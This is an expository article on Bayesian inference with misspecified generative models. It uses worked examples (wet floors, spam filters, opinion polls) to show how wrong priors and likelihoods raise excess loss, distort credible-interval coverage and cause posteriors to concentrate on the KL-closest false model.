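# Misspecified generative models and the limits of optimal Bayesian inference under finite computation

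## What is a generative model, and what makes an inference from it optimal?

Bayesian inference is a way of reasoning from data back to whatever produced them. The reasoner starts with probabilities for the possible causes and an account of how often each cause produces each kind of data, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each cause is given the data observed. Statisticians use it to estimate quantities such as the effect of a drug, and perception scientists use it to describe how an animal works out what object is in front of it from the light in its eye. People in both fields often call the result optimal, and a theorem supports this under certain conditions. Real learners and perceivers seldom meet those conditions, because their model of how the data arose is wrong in places and they cannot carry out the whole calculation.

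The rule is named after Thomas Bayes, an English minister whose essay on the subject appeared in 1763, after his death. Its use in perception has a separate origin in the work of Hermann von Helmholtz, a nineteenth-century German physician and physicist, who held that seeing is an unconscious inference that combines earlier experience with present sensation. Some such inference is unavoidable because the image in the eye does not determine what object produced it. Gershman and Beck point out in *Complex Probabilistic Inference* (2017) that a small object close by and a large one far away can project the same image.

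### A shiny floor

Ma, Kording and Goldreich (2022), in *Bayesian Models of Perception and Action*, consider someone who glances at a shiny floor and wants to know whether it is wet. The wetness is a latent variable, a state of the world that the observer must infer rather than see directly. The shine is the data. Suppose that 10% of floors are wet, and that 80% of wet floors and 40% of dry floors are shiny.

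The prior is the probability of each state before the glance: 0.1 for wet, 0.9 for dry. The likelihood of a state is the probability of the data if that state holds, so for a shiny floor it is 0.8 for wet and 0.4 for dry (likelihoods need not add up to one). Prior and likelihood together make a generative model, which is a joint probability distribution over latent variables and data. Gershman and Beck call it a recipe for generating the data from the latent variables. For the floor, multiplying out the recipe gives four numbers and their totals:

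| | Shiny | Matte | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Dry | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Total | 0.44 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

Inference runs the recipe backwards. Given a shiny floor, only the first column matters, and dividing its entries by their total gives 0.08/0.44 = 0.182 for wet and 0.36/0.44 = 0.818 for dry. These two numbers are the posterior. With z for the latent variable and x for the data, Bayes' rule in general is

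p(z | x) = p(x | z) p(z) / p(x).

A wet floor is twice as likely to be shiny as a dry one, but dry floors are nine times as common, so a shiny floor is still probably dry.

To choose how to walk, the observer needs both the posterior and a loss, which is a number for how bad each action is in each state. Ma and colleagues remark that mistaking a wet floor for a dry one can be far worse than the opposite mistake. As an invented example, suppose careful walking has a loss of 1 on any floor, while normal walking has a loss of 0 on a dry floor and 10 on a wet one. On a shiny floor, normal walking then has a posterior expected loss of 0.182 × 10 = 1.82, so the observer should walk carefully even though the floor is probably dry. On a matte floor, the probability of wet is 0.02/0.56, or about 0.036, so normal walking has an expected loss of only about 0.36 and is the better choice.

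### Why this choice is the best one

A decision rule assigns an action to every observation that might come up. "Slow down on shiny floors only" is a decision rule. Write δ(x) for the action that a rule assigns to x, and L(a, z) for the loss of action a in state z. The expected loss of the rule is

R(δ) = Σₓ Σ_z p(z, x) L(δ(x), z) = Σₓ p(x) Σ_z p(z | x) L(δ(x), z).

The second step splits the joint probability into p(x) times p(z | x). The inner sum is now the posterior expected loss of the action chosen at x. It doesn't depend on what the rule does at other observations, so we can choose the action for each x separately. Since the weights p(x) are never negative, choosing the action with the lowest posterior expected loss at every x minimizes the total. Choosing randomly between actions does not help, because an average of two losses is never below the smaller one. For continuous quantities,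 integrals replace the sums.

The floor example has only four rules to compare. Slowing down only on shiny floors has an expected loss of 0.64. Always slowing down and never slowing down each have an expected loss of 1.00, and slowing down only on matte floors has an expected loss of 1.36.

The theorem is about averages, so the best rule can still be wrong in a particular case. If all mistakes are equally bad, the best rule for the floor is to answer "dry" every time, which is wrong for one floor in ten. Ma and colleagues collect examples from speech, including an Australian newspaper's report that 30,000 pigs were floating down a river, when the farmer had said "30 sows and pigs". Even a listener with an excellent model of English would sometimes mishear a phrase like that. A mistake alone is therefore weak evidence that the inference was bad.

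### What the proof takes for granted

Every expectation in the proof is taken under p, the observer's own model. Expected utility under the modeller's "actual belief model" can differ from expected utility under the true distribution of future observations, and *A survey of Bayesian predictive methods for model assessment, selection and comparison* (Vehtari and Ojanen, 2012) uses a separate symbol for each.

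Let q be the true process, the distribution that produces the latent variables and the data. The Bayes risk is the lowest expected loss that any decision rule can reach under q, and a rule's excess loss is its expected loss under q minus the Bayes risk. The Bayesian choice provably reaches the Bayes risk when p equals q, but the proof gives no bound on its excess loss when p and q differ.

For most of their book, Ma and colleagues assume that the observer's model is correct, but they also mention someone who believes that half of all floors are wet when the truth is 10%. This person's posterior probability of wet is 0.667 on a shiny floor and 0.25 on a matte one. With the losses above, slowing down is the better choice whenever the probability of wet exceeds 0.1, so this person slows down on every floor, at an expected loss of 1.00 instead of 0.64. A milder error can be harmless. Someone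 who believes that 20% of floors are wet has posteriors of 0.333 and 0.077, and walks exactly as a correctly informed person would. Misspecification is therefore distinct from suboptimality. A model is misspecified if it does not match the true process, while an inference is suboptimal if its expected loss exceeds the Bayes risk, whatever the reason.

The proof also requires the exact posterior. Computing it for the floor example takes two multiplications, an addition and a division. But a model with thirty yes-or-no latent variables has about a billion combinations to sum over, and Gershman and Beck regard exact computation as intractable for the models that psychologists use for higher cognition.

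The loss is easier to overlook, but it determines which answer is optimal for a given posterior. The optimal answer is the posterior's mean if the loss is squared error, its median if the loss is absolute error, and its most probable value if every mistake counts the same. These coincide for a symmetric bell-shaped posterior but differ for a lopsided one, so a researcher who scores people by squared error may judge them suboptimal when they were successfully minimising a different loss.

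### Wrong priors and wrong likelihoods

Statisticians usually work with a family of models that differ in the value of a parameter θ, such as the share of dry floors that shine. They treat θ as one more unobserved quantity and infer it from data with the same mathematics that the observer uses to infer wetness. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, calls such a family correctly specified if some value of θ gives the distribution that the data really came from, and misspecified if no value does. He leaves open whether the model or the data is at fault. A stray measurement, for example, may be a recording error or a sign that the model lacks a component.

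Under this definition, a poor prior over θ differs from a misspecified family. An observer who treats the share of wet floors as unknown but expects it to be near a half has a poor prior within a family that contains the truth. If the observer instead fixes the share at a half, the family is misspecified because it excludes the truth.

A wrong prior and a wrong likelihood have different effects as evidence accumulates. The observer with the 50% prior starts with odds of wet against dry of 1 to 1, when the correct odds are 1 to 9. Each independent clue multiplies those odds, so they stay nine times too high, but after enough good clues a factor of nine hardly matters. By contrast, a wrong likelihood adds a new error with every clue. Suppose the cleaners have started waxing, so that 80% of dry floors now shine too. Shine then carries no information about wetness, yet an observer using the old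 figures still doubles the odds of wet at every shiny floor. Jewson states that, for models with finitely many parameters, the prior's influence shrinks as the sample grows, while more data generally cannot correct a wrong likelihood. Data also cannot correct a prior of exactly zero on the truth, because zero times anything is zero.

Jewson thinks misspecification is very common because the assumptions behind Bayes' rule almost never hold in practice. A full prior over a continuous parameter requires infinitely many probability judgements, which nobody has time to make, and modern data often have too many dimensions for anyone to correctly model how they were generated.

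### Is the truth among the candidates?

In their 1994 textbook *Bayesian Theory*, José Bernardo and Adrian Smith classified model comparison problems by how the set of candidate models, which they call M, relates to the true process. In the M-closed view, one of the candidates is the true process, but the modeller doesn't know which. Each model's posterior probability is then the probability that it is the true process, and the modeller can average the candidates' predictions using these probabilities as weights. Vehtari and Ojanen find literal cases rare, and give the example of a computer simulation that draws its data from one of the candidates. They add that such averaging has produced good predictions in practice, so it is often not too unreasonable to act as if one of the candidates were true.

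In the other two views, the candidates are only stand-ins. In the M-completed view (many authors write "M-complete"), the modeller has a fuller belief model and judges the simpler candidates against it. In the M-open view, the modeller has no such model, "perhaps because we lack the time or competence to provide it", as Gutiérrez-Peña (2022) writes in *Model selection as point estimation*. He says that assigning probabilities to the candidates makes no sense in either view.

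For example, suppose that 70% of dry floors in a building shine, and that an observer considers only two candidate rates, 40% and 80%, with equal prior probability. The observer checks a hundred dry floors and finds seventy shiny. Each shiny floor multiplies the odds for the 80% candidate by 0.8/0.4 = 2, and each matte one multiplies them by 0.2/0.6 = 1/3. The final odds are 2⁷⁰/3³⁰, or about 5.7 million to one, in favour of a false candidate. Because the probabilities of the two candidates must add up to one, they show only that 80% fits much better than 40%.

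When no belief model is available, researchers usually judge candidate models by cross-validation. They set aside part of the data, fit each candidate to the rest, and score its predictions of the part set aside. *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) describes this as treating the observations as draws from the true process without modelling that process.

Usage varies. *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (2024) calls a problem M-complete if people can conceive of the true process but cannot put it on the list of candidates, and M-open if they cannot even conceive of it, and notes that not everyone agrees. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) takes the "data generating process" to be what a decision maker would believe after unlimited reflection, so any model written down in finite time approximates that person's beliefs. Jewson uses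 M-open for applying Bayes' rule with a model known to be false. His usage is the most convenient because it depends only on whether the candidates include the true process.

### How far a model is from the truth

If every candidate is false, it helps to have a measure of how false each one is. The standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, the expected log ratio of two distributions:

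KL(q‖p) = Σₓ q(x) log ( q(x) / p(x) ).

The expectation is taken under the first distribution, which here is the truth. For the dry floors, using natural logarithms, the 80% candidate has a divergence of 0.7 log(0.7/0.8) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.2) = −0.093 + 0.122 = 0.028. The 40% candidate has a divergence of 0.7 log(0.7/0.4) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.6) = 0.392 − 0.208 = 0.184. The gap is 0.156 per floor, or 15.6 over a hundred floors, and e to the power 15.6 is roughly the 5.7 million found above.

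The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. This follows from the inequality log t ≤ t − 1, which gives Σ q log(p/q) ≤ Σ q (p/q − 1) ≤ 0. If p gives zero probability to something that can happen, the divergence is infinite. The order of the two distributions also matters. For the 80% candidate, KL(q‖p) is 0.028 and KL(p‖q) is 0.026, and in other cases the difference is large.

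KL divergence fits into the earlier framework of losses. Let the action be to announce a probability distribution for the next observation, and let the loss be minus the logarithm of the probability announced for what then happens. Vehtari and Ojanen show that announcing one's actual belief minimizes the expected loss, and that the extra expected loss from any other announcement is a KL divergence. So under this loss, KL(q‖p) is the extra expected loss from predicting with p when the truth is q. Other losses can rank models differently. Suppose the true probability that a floor is wet is 0.12, and one model gives 0.09 while another gives 0.30. The first model is about eighteen times closer in KL divergence. But slowing down has the lower expected loss when the probability is above 0.1, so a person who relies on the first model walks normally, at an expected loss of 1.2, and a person who relies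 on the second slows down and loses 1.

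## Why does a wrong model cost accuracy, and how much?

An observer with a wrong model chooses actions by averaging losses under the model p, while the losses that actually occur follow the true process q. For a single inference with a fixed model, we can calculate exactly what this substitution costs. (Most of the papers cited below use the letters the other way round, with P for the truth and Q for the model.)

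### The cost is never negative

Write a_p(x) for the action that the observer picks after seeing x, and a_q(x) for the action that someone with the true posterior would pick. The observer's excess loss is

Σₓ q(x) [ Σ_z q(z | x) L(a_p(x), z) − Σ_z q(z | x) L(a_q(x), z) ].

By definition, no action has a lower expected loss under q(z | x) than a_q(x). Each bracket is therefore zero or positive, and so is their weighted sum. The wrong model can give a lower loss on a particular occasion by luck, but not on average. This result assumes that both people can compute their posteriors exactly.

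The excess is zero only if every bracket with a positive weight is zero, which means that a_p(x) must be a best action under the true posterior for every observation that can occur (for continuous data, for all observations outside a set of probability zero). So inference with a wrong model can still be optimal.

In the floor example, the observer with the 50% prior had an expected loss of 1.00 instead of 0.64. The excess of 0.36 comes entirely from matte floors. They make up 56% of all floors, and walking normally on them would reduce the average loss by 0.643 (0.56 × 0.643 = 0.36).

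### When a wrong model costs nothing

The exception covers many cases when there are only a few possible actions. For a spam filter where both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best label for a message with a true spam probability of 0.7 is "spam". The filter chooses that label whether it estimates the probability as 0.51 or 0.99. If it estimates 0.49, it chooses "not spam", and the chance of a mistake rises from 0.3 to 0.7. Under zero-one loss, which counts every mistake as 1, the model's distribution can be badly wrong without reducing accuracy, as long as the value it ranks as most probable is the right one.

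Whether an error is harmless depends on the loss function as well as the model. The observer who believes that 20% of floors are wet has no excess loss when the loss from a fall is 10. If the loss from a fall is only 4, slowing down is worthwhile only when the probability of wet exceeds 0.25. On a shiny floor the true posterior is 0.182, but the same model gives 0.333, so the observer slows down unnecessarily. The excess loss is 0.44 × (1 − 0.727) = 0.12.

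Some losses leave no such slack. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, turn any decision problem into a score for announced probabilities by giving each announcement the loss of the action it would recommend. Announcing the true probabilities always gives the lowest expected score, which makes the score proper. A score is strictly proper if only the true probabilities reach this minimum. The score built from zero-one loss is proper but not strictly proper. Log loss (minus the logarithm of the probability announced for what happens) is strictly proper, as *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) shows, so every error in the posterior raises the expected loss.

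### How bad can it get?

If losses are bounded, a model that is only slightly wrong causes little excess loss. Xu (2020) proves several results of this kind in *Continuity of Generalized Entropy and Statistical Learning*. The simplest uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If all losses lie between 0 and 1, the excess loss is at most twice the total variation distance between the joint distributions p and q of latent variables and data.

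The argument splits the excess loss into three parts. Write R_q for expected loss under the truth and R_p for expected loss under the model. Then

R_q(a_p) − R_q(a_q) = [R_q(a_p) − R_p(a_p)] + [R_p(a_p) − R_p(a_q)] + [R_p(a_q) − R_q(a_q)].

The middle term is zero or negative because a_p is the best rule under p. Each of the other two terms compares the expected loss of one fixed rule under two distributions, so it is at most the total variation distance. Their sum is therefore at most twice that distance, which Pinsker's inequality bounds by √(2 KL(q‖p)).

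These bounds are often loose. The observer with the 50% prior has a total variation distance of 0.4 from the truth, so the bound on the extra error rate for saying "wet" or "dry" is 0.8. The actual error rate rises by only 0.28, from 0.10 to 0.38. But no constant smaller than 2 would work in general. *Multi-Turn Reflective Masking Elicits Reasoning in Mask Diffusion Models* (2026), a paper on language models, gives the extreme case when it restates the classifier version of the bound from a textbook by Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi. In that case, one label is certainly correct, but the model gives it a probability just below a half. The classifier is always wrong, so the extra error rate is 1, while the distance is just above a half and the bound is therefore just above 1.

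If losses have no upper limit, a model with a small divergence from the truth can still cause a large loss. Suppose a quantity is always 0, but a model gives it a 0.999 chance of being 0 and a 0.001 chance of being 10,000. The KL divergence from truth to model is about 0.001. But the model's mean is 10, so an observer who reports the mean has a squared error of 100 every time, while reporting 0 would give no error.

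### Log loss and squared error

For two common losses, the excess has an exact formula. Under log loss, predicting with p when the truth is q has an extra expected loss of KL(q‖p). Here the two distributions are the posteriors after x, so averaging over observations gives

excess log loss = Σₓ q(x) KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z | x) ).

If only the prior is wrong, the total divergence between the true and assumed joint distributions equals the divergence between the priors, because the correct likelihood adds nothing. For the 50% prior, this total is a KL divergence of 0.368. After one glance at a floor, an average of 0.316 remains in the posterior. The other 0.052 is the divergence between the true frequency of shine, 44% of floors, and the 60% this observer expects.

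*Information, Estimation, and Prediction for Discrete Memoryless Channels via Poissonization* (2026) analyzes a simple case in which each observation either reveals a symbol exactly or shows only that it was erased. The wrong prior has its full effect on accuracy until the first informative observation and no effect afterwards. If the number of informative observations follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of two, the chance of having had none is e⁻², so about 14% of the prior's divergence remains.

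Under squared error, the observer reports the posterior mean m_p(x), and the best report is the true posterior mean m_q(x). Write the observer's error as (z − m_q) + (m_q − m_p) and square it. The cross term averages to zero, since z − m_q has mean zero under the true posterior. What remains is the true posterior variance, which nobody can avoid, plus (m_q − m_p)². So

excess squared error = Σₓ q(x) ( m_p(x) − m_q(x) )².

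This formula holds for a wrong prior, a wrong likelihood or both. *Optimum Estimation via Gradients of Partition Functions and Information Measures* (Merhav, 2009) gives the total error of the posterior mean under any wrong joint distribution. Subtracting the Bayes risk from that expression leaves the squared gap above.

The table compares the two mistaken observers under four losses. For squared error, wet counts as 1 and dry as 0, so the posterior mean is the probability of wet.

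| Believed share of wet floors (truth: 10%) | Excess loss in walking (a fall costs 10) | Extra error rate in saying "wet" or "dry" | Excess log loss | Excess squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.033 | 0.011 |
| 50% | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.316 | 0.129 |

The Bayes risk for squared error is 0.085, so the second observer's average squared error is about two and a half times the minimum.

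Squared error depends only on the posterior mean, so a wrong model that gets the mean right has no excess loss. For example, if a quantity and the noise in its measurement both follow normal distributions with mean zero and standard deviation 1, the best estimate is half the measured value. An observer who believes that both standard deviations are 0.5 makes the same estimate, since only their ratio matters. But this observer's posterior is half as wide as it should be, so its 95% intervals contain the true value only about 67% of the time.

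### Verdú's identity

Log loss and squared error look like quite different ways of charging for a mistake. Verdú (2010), in *Mismatched estimation and relative entropy*, found an exact link between them. ("Relative entropy" is another name for KL divergence.) Someone wants to estimate a quantity X from a measurement with bell-shaped noise. The signal-to-noise ratio s says how strong the signal is: the measurement is √s X plus noise of variance 1. The observer knows the noise but has a prior p for X when the true distribution is q. Let mse_p(s) be the observer's mean squared error at ratio s, and mmse(s) the lowest that anyone could reach. Then

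KL(q‖p) = ½ ∫₀^∞ [ mse_p(s) − mmse(s) ] ds.

The excess squared error, integrated over all signal-to-noise ratios from zero to infinity, equals twice the KL divergence between the two priors.

The reason is fairly easy to see in the observation model used in *Pointwise Relations between Information and Estimation in Gaussian Noise* (Venkat and Weissman, 2011), where the signal emerges gradually from the noise as a series of very faint glimpses. Before each glimpse, the observer predicts that it will centre on m_p, but the correct prediction is m_q. The KL divergence between two bell curves with the same variance is the squared distance between their means divided by twice the variance. For a glimpse that raises the signal-to-noise ratio by a small amount ds, this is ½(m_p − m_q)² ds, and the squared gap is the excess squared error from the previous formula. Adding up the glimpses gives the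 divergence between the two distributions of the whole record, which equals the divergence between the priors once the record reveals X exactly.

For example, suppose X has a true mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the observer's prior has the same standard deviation but a mean of 0. At ratio s, the observer's posterior mean differs from the correct one by 2/(1 + s), so the excess squared error is 4/(1 + s)². This excess is 4 with no data, 1 when s is 1, and 0.25 when s is 3. The total area under the curve of excess error against s is 4, and half of that area equals the KL divergence between the true distribution and the observer's prior, which is 2.

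Consequently, every wrong prior adds error at some noise level. Ma, Baron and Beirami (2015), in *Mismatched Estimation in Large Linear Systems*, state a stronger result for this setting, that any wrong prior adds error at every noise level. They also study problems with many unknowns, where each measurement mixes all of them. Errors about the other unknowns then act as additional noise on each one, so a wrong prior adds more error than it would for a single unknown. In one of their examples, 10% of the unknowns are 1 and the rest are 0, the observer believes that 20% are 1, and there is one measurement for every five unknowns. From the figures they give, the wrong prior adds about 0.012 to a minimum squared error of about 0.062. Their derivation relies on a method that they say lacks rigorous justification.

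Merhav points out that the identity allows for a wrong prior but not a wrong noise model, so it does not conflict with the case of the observer above who got both standard deviations wrong and lost no accuracy. The identity also holds only on average. Venkat and Weissman show that in a single run, the log ratio of the two models' probabilities for the data differs from half the accumulated gap in squared error by a random amount. The variance of this difference is twice the KL divergence between the two distributions of the data. In the example just given, the standard deviation of this difference approaches 2, as does the divergence.

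A later paper, *Mutual Information, Relative Entropy and Estimation Error in Semi-martingale Channels* (Jiao, Venkat and Weissman, 2017), extends the identity to other kinds of noise, including random counts such as photon arrivals, for which a different loss replaces squared error. *Conservation Laws for Diffusion Models* (Aharoni and Pfister, 2026) applies the same idea to diffusion models, AI systems that generate images or text by removing noise step by step. The paper measures how well a model fits the data by adding up its errors in removing noise over all noise levels.

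### Two opinion polls

A wrong likelihood can do two kinds of harm at once. An example from *Not Noisy, Just Wrong* (Beck, Ma and colleagues, 2012) helps distinguish them. A politician hires two polling companies to measure an approval rating whose true value is 60%. Company A asks 900 people and company B asks 100. The best estimate weights the two results by sample size, 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, but a politician who assumes the samples are equally large takes the plain average.

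The variance of a poll of n people is 0.6 × 0.4/n. With the right weights, the estimate has a standard deviation of √(0.24/1000), or 1.55 percentage points. With equal weights, it is ½√(0.24/900 + 0.24/100), or 2.58 points. The politician would do better to ignore B's poll, because A's alone has a standard deviation of 1.63 points. A properly weighted estimate from 360 interviews would be as accurate as the equally weighted one from 1,000. The squared-gap formula gives the same result. The average squared difference between the two estimates is 4.27, and adding the unavoidable variance of 2.40 gives 6.67, the square of 2.58.

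Beck and colleagues stress that the extra variability does not come from extra noise, since both estimates use the same two numbers and the plain average is deterministic. They also argue that much of the variability in human and animal behaviour has the same origin.

Besides making the estimate less accurate, the wrong model makes the politician overconfident in it. If the politician thinks each company asked 500 people, they will calculate a standard deviation of √(0.24/1000), or 1.55 points, and report a 95% interval of about 3.0 points either way. The estimate's real standard deviation is 2.58 points, so this interval contains the true rating only about 76% of the time.

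Wrong beliefs about the polls' sample sizes can distort the reported uncertainty without making the estimate worse, because the estimate depends only on the ratio of the believed sizes, while the reported uncertainty depends on their total. The table shows six sets of beliefs about the same two polls. The last column gives the excess log loss if the politician starts with a flat prior over approval ratings and announces the whole posterior, treated as a bell curve.

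| Believed sample sizes (A, B) | Actual standard deviation | Reported standard deviation | Coverage of 95% intervals | Excess log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900, 100 (true) | 1.55 | 1.55 | 95% | 0 |
| 180, 180 | 2.58 | 2.58 | 95% | 0.51 |
| 100, 100 | 2.58 | 3.46 | 99% | 0.58 |
| 500, 500 | 2.58 | 1.55 | 76% | 0.89 |
| 900, 900 | 2.58 | 1.15 | 62% | 1.71 |
| 9,000, 1,000 | 1.55 | 0.49 | 46% | 3.35 |

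The politician who believes in two samples of 180 has a less accurate estimate, but the uncertainty they assign to it happens to be about right. Comparing that row with the 500, 500 row shows that 0.51 of the second politician's excess log loss of 0.89 comes from the poorer estimate and 0.38 from false confidence.

Beck and colleagues mostly treat uncertainty on a single occasion as equivalent to variability across occasions, but they note that the two are equal only under certain conditions. A wrong model can easily break that equality, as it does in four of the six rows. The politician in the last row is the most extreme case. His estimates are as good as anyone's could be, so a test based on squared error would not reveal a problem, even though more than half of his reported intervals miss the true value.

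## Does more data correct a wrong model?

The politician with two polls relied on fixed beliefs about how many people each company had asked. Someone with a lot of data can estimate such quantities instead, which usually works if one of the models they are considering is correct. If none is, their beliefs still tend to settle on one, often with great confidence.

### The best-fitting falsehood

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions, as data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the parameters within the prior's range that give the model the smallest KL divergence from the true process. If there is only one such parameter, it is called the KL-closest parameter and written θ* here.

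The result follows from the law of large numbers, and Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, give a short version of the argument. Compare two parameter values, θ₁ and θ₂, after n independent observations. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by one likelihood ratio per observation, so

(1/n) log(posterior odds) = (1/n) log(prior odds) + (1/n) Σᵢ log [ p(xᵢ | θ₁) / p(xᵢ | θ₂) ].

As n grows, the prior's term vanishes and the average of the log ratios approaches its expectation under the true process q. Adding and subtracting log q(x) inside that expectation gives KL(q‖p_θ₂) − KL(q‖p_θ₁). The odds therefore grow or shrink exponentially, at a rate equal to the difference between the two divergences. In the building where 70% of dry floors shine, that difference was 0.156 per floor, so after a thousand floors, 700 of them shiny, the odds in favour of the 80% candidate would be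 a 68-digit number.

More data can make a learner nearly certain of θ* without making θ* worth knowing. Suppose y equals x squared plus some noise, and a learner fits a straight line. If x ranges evenly from 0 to 1, the best-fitting line has a slope of 1. If x ranges from 1 to 2, the slope is 3. Two learners with a million observations each, one from each range, could be nearly certain of these different slopes, and each would be right about the best line for their own data. Econometricians call θ* the pseudo-true value. *True and Pseudo True Parameters* (2026) points out that statistical guarantees about it don't establish how it relates to the quantity an economist wanted to know. The paper quotes the econometrician Halbert White's 1982 warning that the estimator's limit "may or may not be consistent for particular parameters of interest".

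### When several parameters fit equally well

Berk also showed that the posterior need not converge if several parameters tie for closest to the truth. Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner considers only a 40% and a 60% chance of heads, which are equally far from the truth. Each head multiplies the odds for 60% by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the log odds follow a random walk. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about a hundred, and the posterior has roughly a 91% chance of giving one of the two false candidates a probability above 99%. But the walk keeps returning to zero, so the learner will keep switching between near certainty in one candidate and near certainty in the other.

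When the parameters form a continuum and several fit equally well, the posterior can still favor some over others. Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, proves that the posterior concentrates on the best-fitting parameters with the smallest "local learning coefficient", which measures how quickly the volume of parameters that fit almost as well shrinks as the allowed difference in fit gets smaller.

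Jin's running example is a worker whose career has stalled. Ability q and circumstances c both lie between 0 and 1, and the worker sees two noisy measures of output with means q(c − d) and q(q − c), where d is a known constant between 0 and 1. Both measures average zero. This could be because the worker has no ability, in which case circumstances make no difference, or because ability and circumstances both equal d, which makes both differences zero. After n observations, the data can't rule out parameters whose divergence from the truth is below about 1/n. These parameters form a strip of width proportional to 1/√n around zero ability and a patch of area proportional to 1/n around the other explanation. The odds in favour of "no ability" therefore grow in proportion to √n, although both explanations fit perfectly. The worker's family of models contains the truth, but the theorem also covers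 misspecified families.

### Why credible intervals lose their coverage

Even if θ* is the quantity of interest, the posterior can misstate how precisely the data determine it. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem rules this out in large samples when the model is correct, smooth and has finitely many parameters. The posterior then approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum likelihood estimate, the parameter value that makes the data most probable, and its width matches the variation of that estimate across repeated samples. A 95% credible interval, which holds 95% of the posterior probability, therefore contains the true value in about 95% of those samples.

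Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved a version for wrong models. The posterior still approaches a normal distribution around the maximum likelihood estimate, and the estimate approaches θ*. But the width of the posterior generally no longer matches the variation of the estimate. Let V be the second derivative of the KL divergence at θ*, which says how sharply the expected fit worsens as the parameter moves away. Let J be the variance, under the true process, of the score, meaning the derivative of the log-likelihood of one observation at θ*. Then, for large n,

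posterior variance ≈ V⁻¹ / n,

actual variance of the estimate ≈ V⁻¹ J V⁻¹ / n.

With several parameters, V and J are matrices, and the lower expression is called the sandwich covariance because J sits between two copies of V⁻¹. If the model is correct, J equals V and the two expressions agree. They usually differ when the model is wrong, because the posterior's width depends only on the curvature, while the estimate's real variation also depends on how much the score fluctuates in the actual data.

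Kleijn and van der Vaart illustrate this with a normal model whose variance is fixed at 1. Suppose a learner uses this model to infer a mean from 100 measurements whose true variance is 4, so V is 1 and J is 4. With a flat prior, the posterior standard deviation is √(1/100) = 0.1. (A prior with a variance of 1 barely changes it, to 0.0995, according to the formula that Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025) derive for the same model in *The Bayesian Way*.) The real standard deviation of the sample mean is √(4/100) = 0.2. The learner's 95% interval extends 0.196 either side of the sample mean, or 0.98 real standard deviations, so it contains the true mean about 67% of the time.

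With 10,000 measurements, the two standard deviations fall to 0.01 and 0.02, and coverage is still 67%. More data improve the estimate here but not the calibration of its intervals. If the true variance were 100, the intervals would be much too narrow and would cover the mean about 16% of the time. If it were 0.25, they would be too wide and would cover the mean about 99.99% of the time.

In this example the learner could treat the variance as unknown and would soon learn from the data that it is close to 4. Often it is less obvious which assumption has failed. Müller (2013), in *Risk of Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models, and the Sandwich Covariance Matrix*, proposes replacing the posterior with a normal distribution that has the same centre and the sandwich covariance. He proves that this generally lowers the expected loss of inferences about θ* in large samples. For the learner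 above, reporting a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 0.1 lowers the average log loss by 0.81, whatever the sample size. The replacement does not change the squared error, because the centre stays the same, and for the same reason it does not help someone for whom θ* is the wrong quantity to estimate.

These theorems need technical conditions, but not always the same ones. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (Brunel, 2026) drops the usual smoothness requirements for models whose log-likelihood is concave in the parameter. *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification* (Wang and Blei) proves that variational posteriors, which come from optimising over simpler distributions, also centre on the KL-closest value.

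### The closest model can be the wrong one to use

By Berk's theorem, the posterior favours the model with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, but that model may do worse on the loss the learner cares about. Suppose 70% of the spam filter's messages are spam, and it has only two models, one that gives every message a 49% chance of being spam and one that gives it a 99% chance. Their KL divergences from the truth are 0.09 and 0.78. If seventy of the first hundred messages are spam, the odds in favour of the 49% model are about 10³⁰ to one. The filter then labels everything "not spam" and is wrong 70% of the time, whereas with the 99% model it would label everything "spam" and be wrong 30% of the time. More data will not correct this, because they further increase the odds in favour of the 49% model.

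Grünwald and Langford (2007), in *Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification*, found a different failure, in which the posterior never reaches the KL-closest model. In their problem, a learner has an infinite list of classifiers that predict a yes-or-no label. One good classifier has an error rate of, say, 20%, and all the others have an error rate of 35%. The others are always right on the easy 30% of examples and guess at random, independently of one another, on the hard 70%. The learner assumes that the best classifier makes mistakes at the same rate on every input, which is a common way of turning classifiers into probability models. This assumption is false here, but the good classifier is still both the most accurate and the KL-closest.

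After 100,000 examples, about 70,000 of them hard, any given bad classifier has a 2⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ chance of having guessed every label correctly, so one of roughly the first 2⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ classifiers will have done so. Grünwald and Langford use priors that fall slowly down the list. The k-th classifier has a prior of about 1/k, so this lucky classifier has a prior of about 2⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰. It gives the observed labels a probability close to 1. The good classifier has made about 20,000 mistakes, and even with its error rate set to the best-fitting value, it gives the labels a probability of only about 2⁻⁷²²⁰⁰. The posterior therefore favours the lucky classifier by a factor of around 2²²⁰⁰. The lucky classifier soon makes mistakes on new examples, but by then another classifier further down the list has guessed every label in the larger sample correctly.

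The learner's error rate therefore stays near 35% however much data it receives. Averaging over the whole posterior doesn't help either if the bad classifiers do slightly worse than chance on hard examples. Grünwald and Langford show that when the best classifier's error rate is 20%, the gap between it and the learner's can come arbitrarily close to 16.1 percentage points. They also prove an upper bound on the Bayesian learner's long-run average error rate. For example, if the best classifier is wrong 1% of the time, that average cannot exceed about 8%, and in their construction it reaches about 4%.

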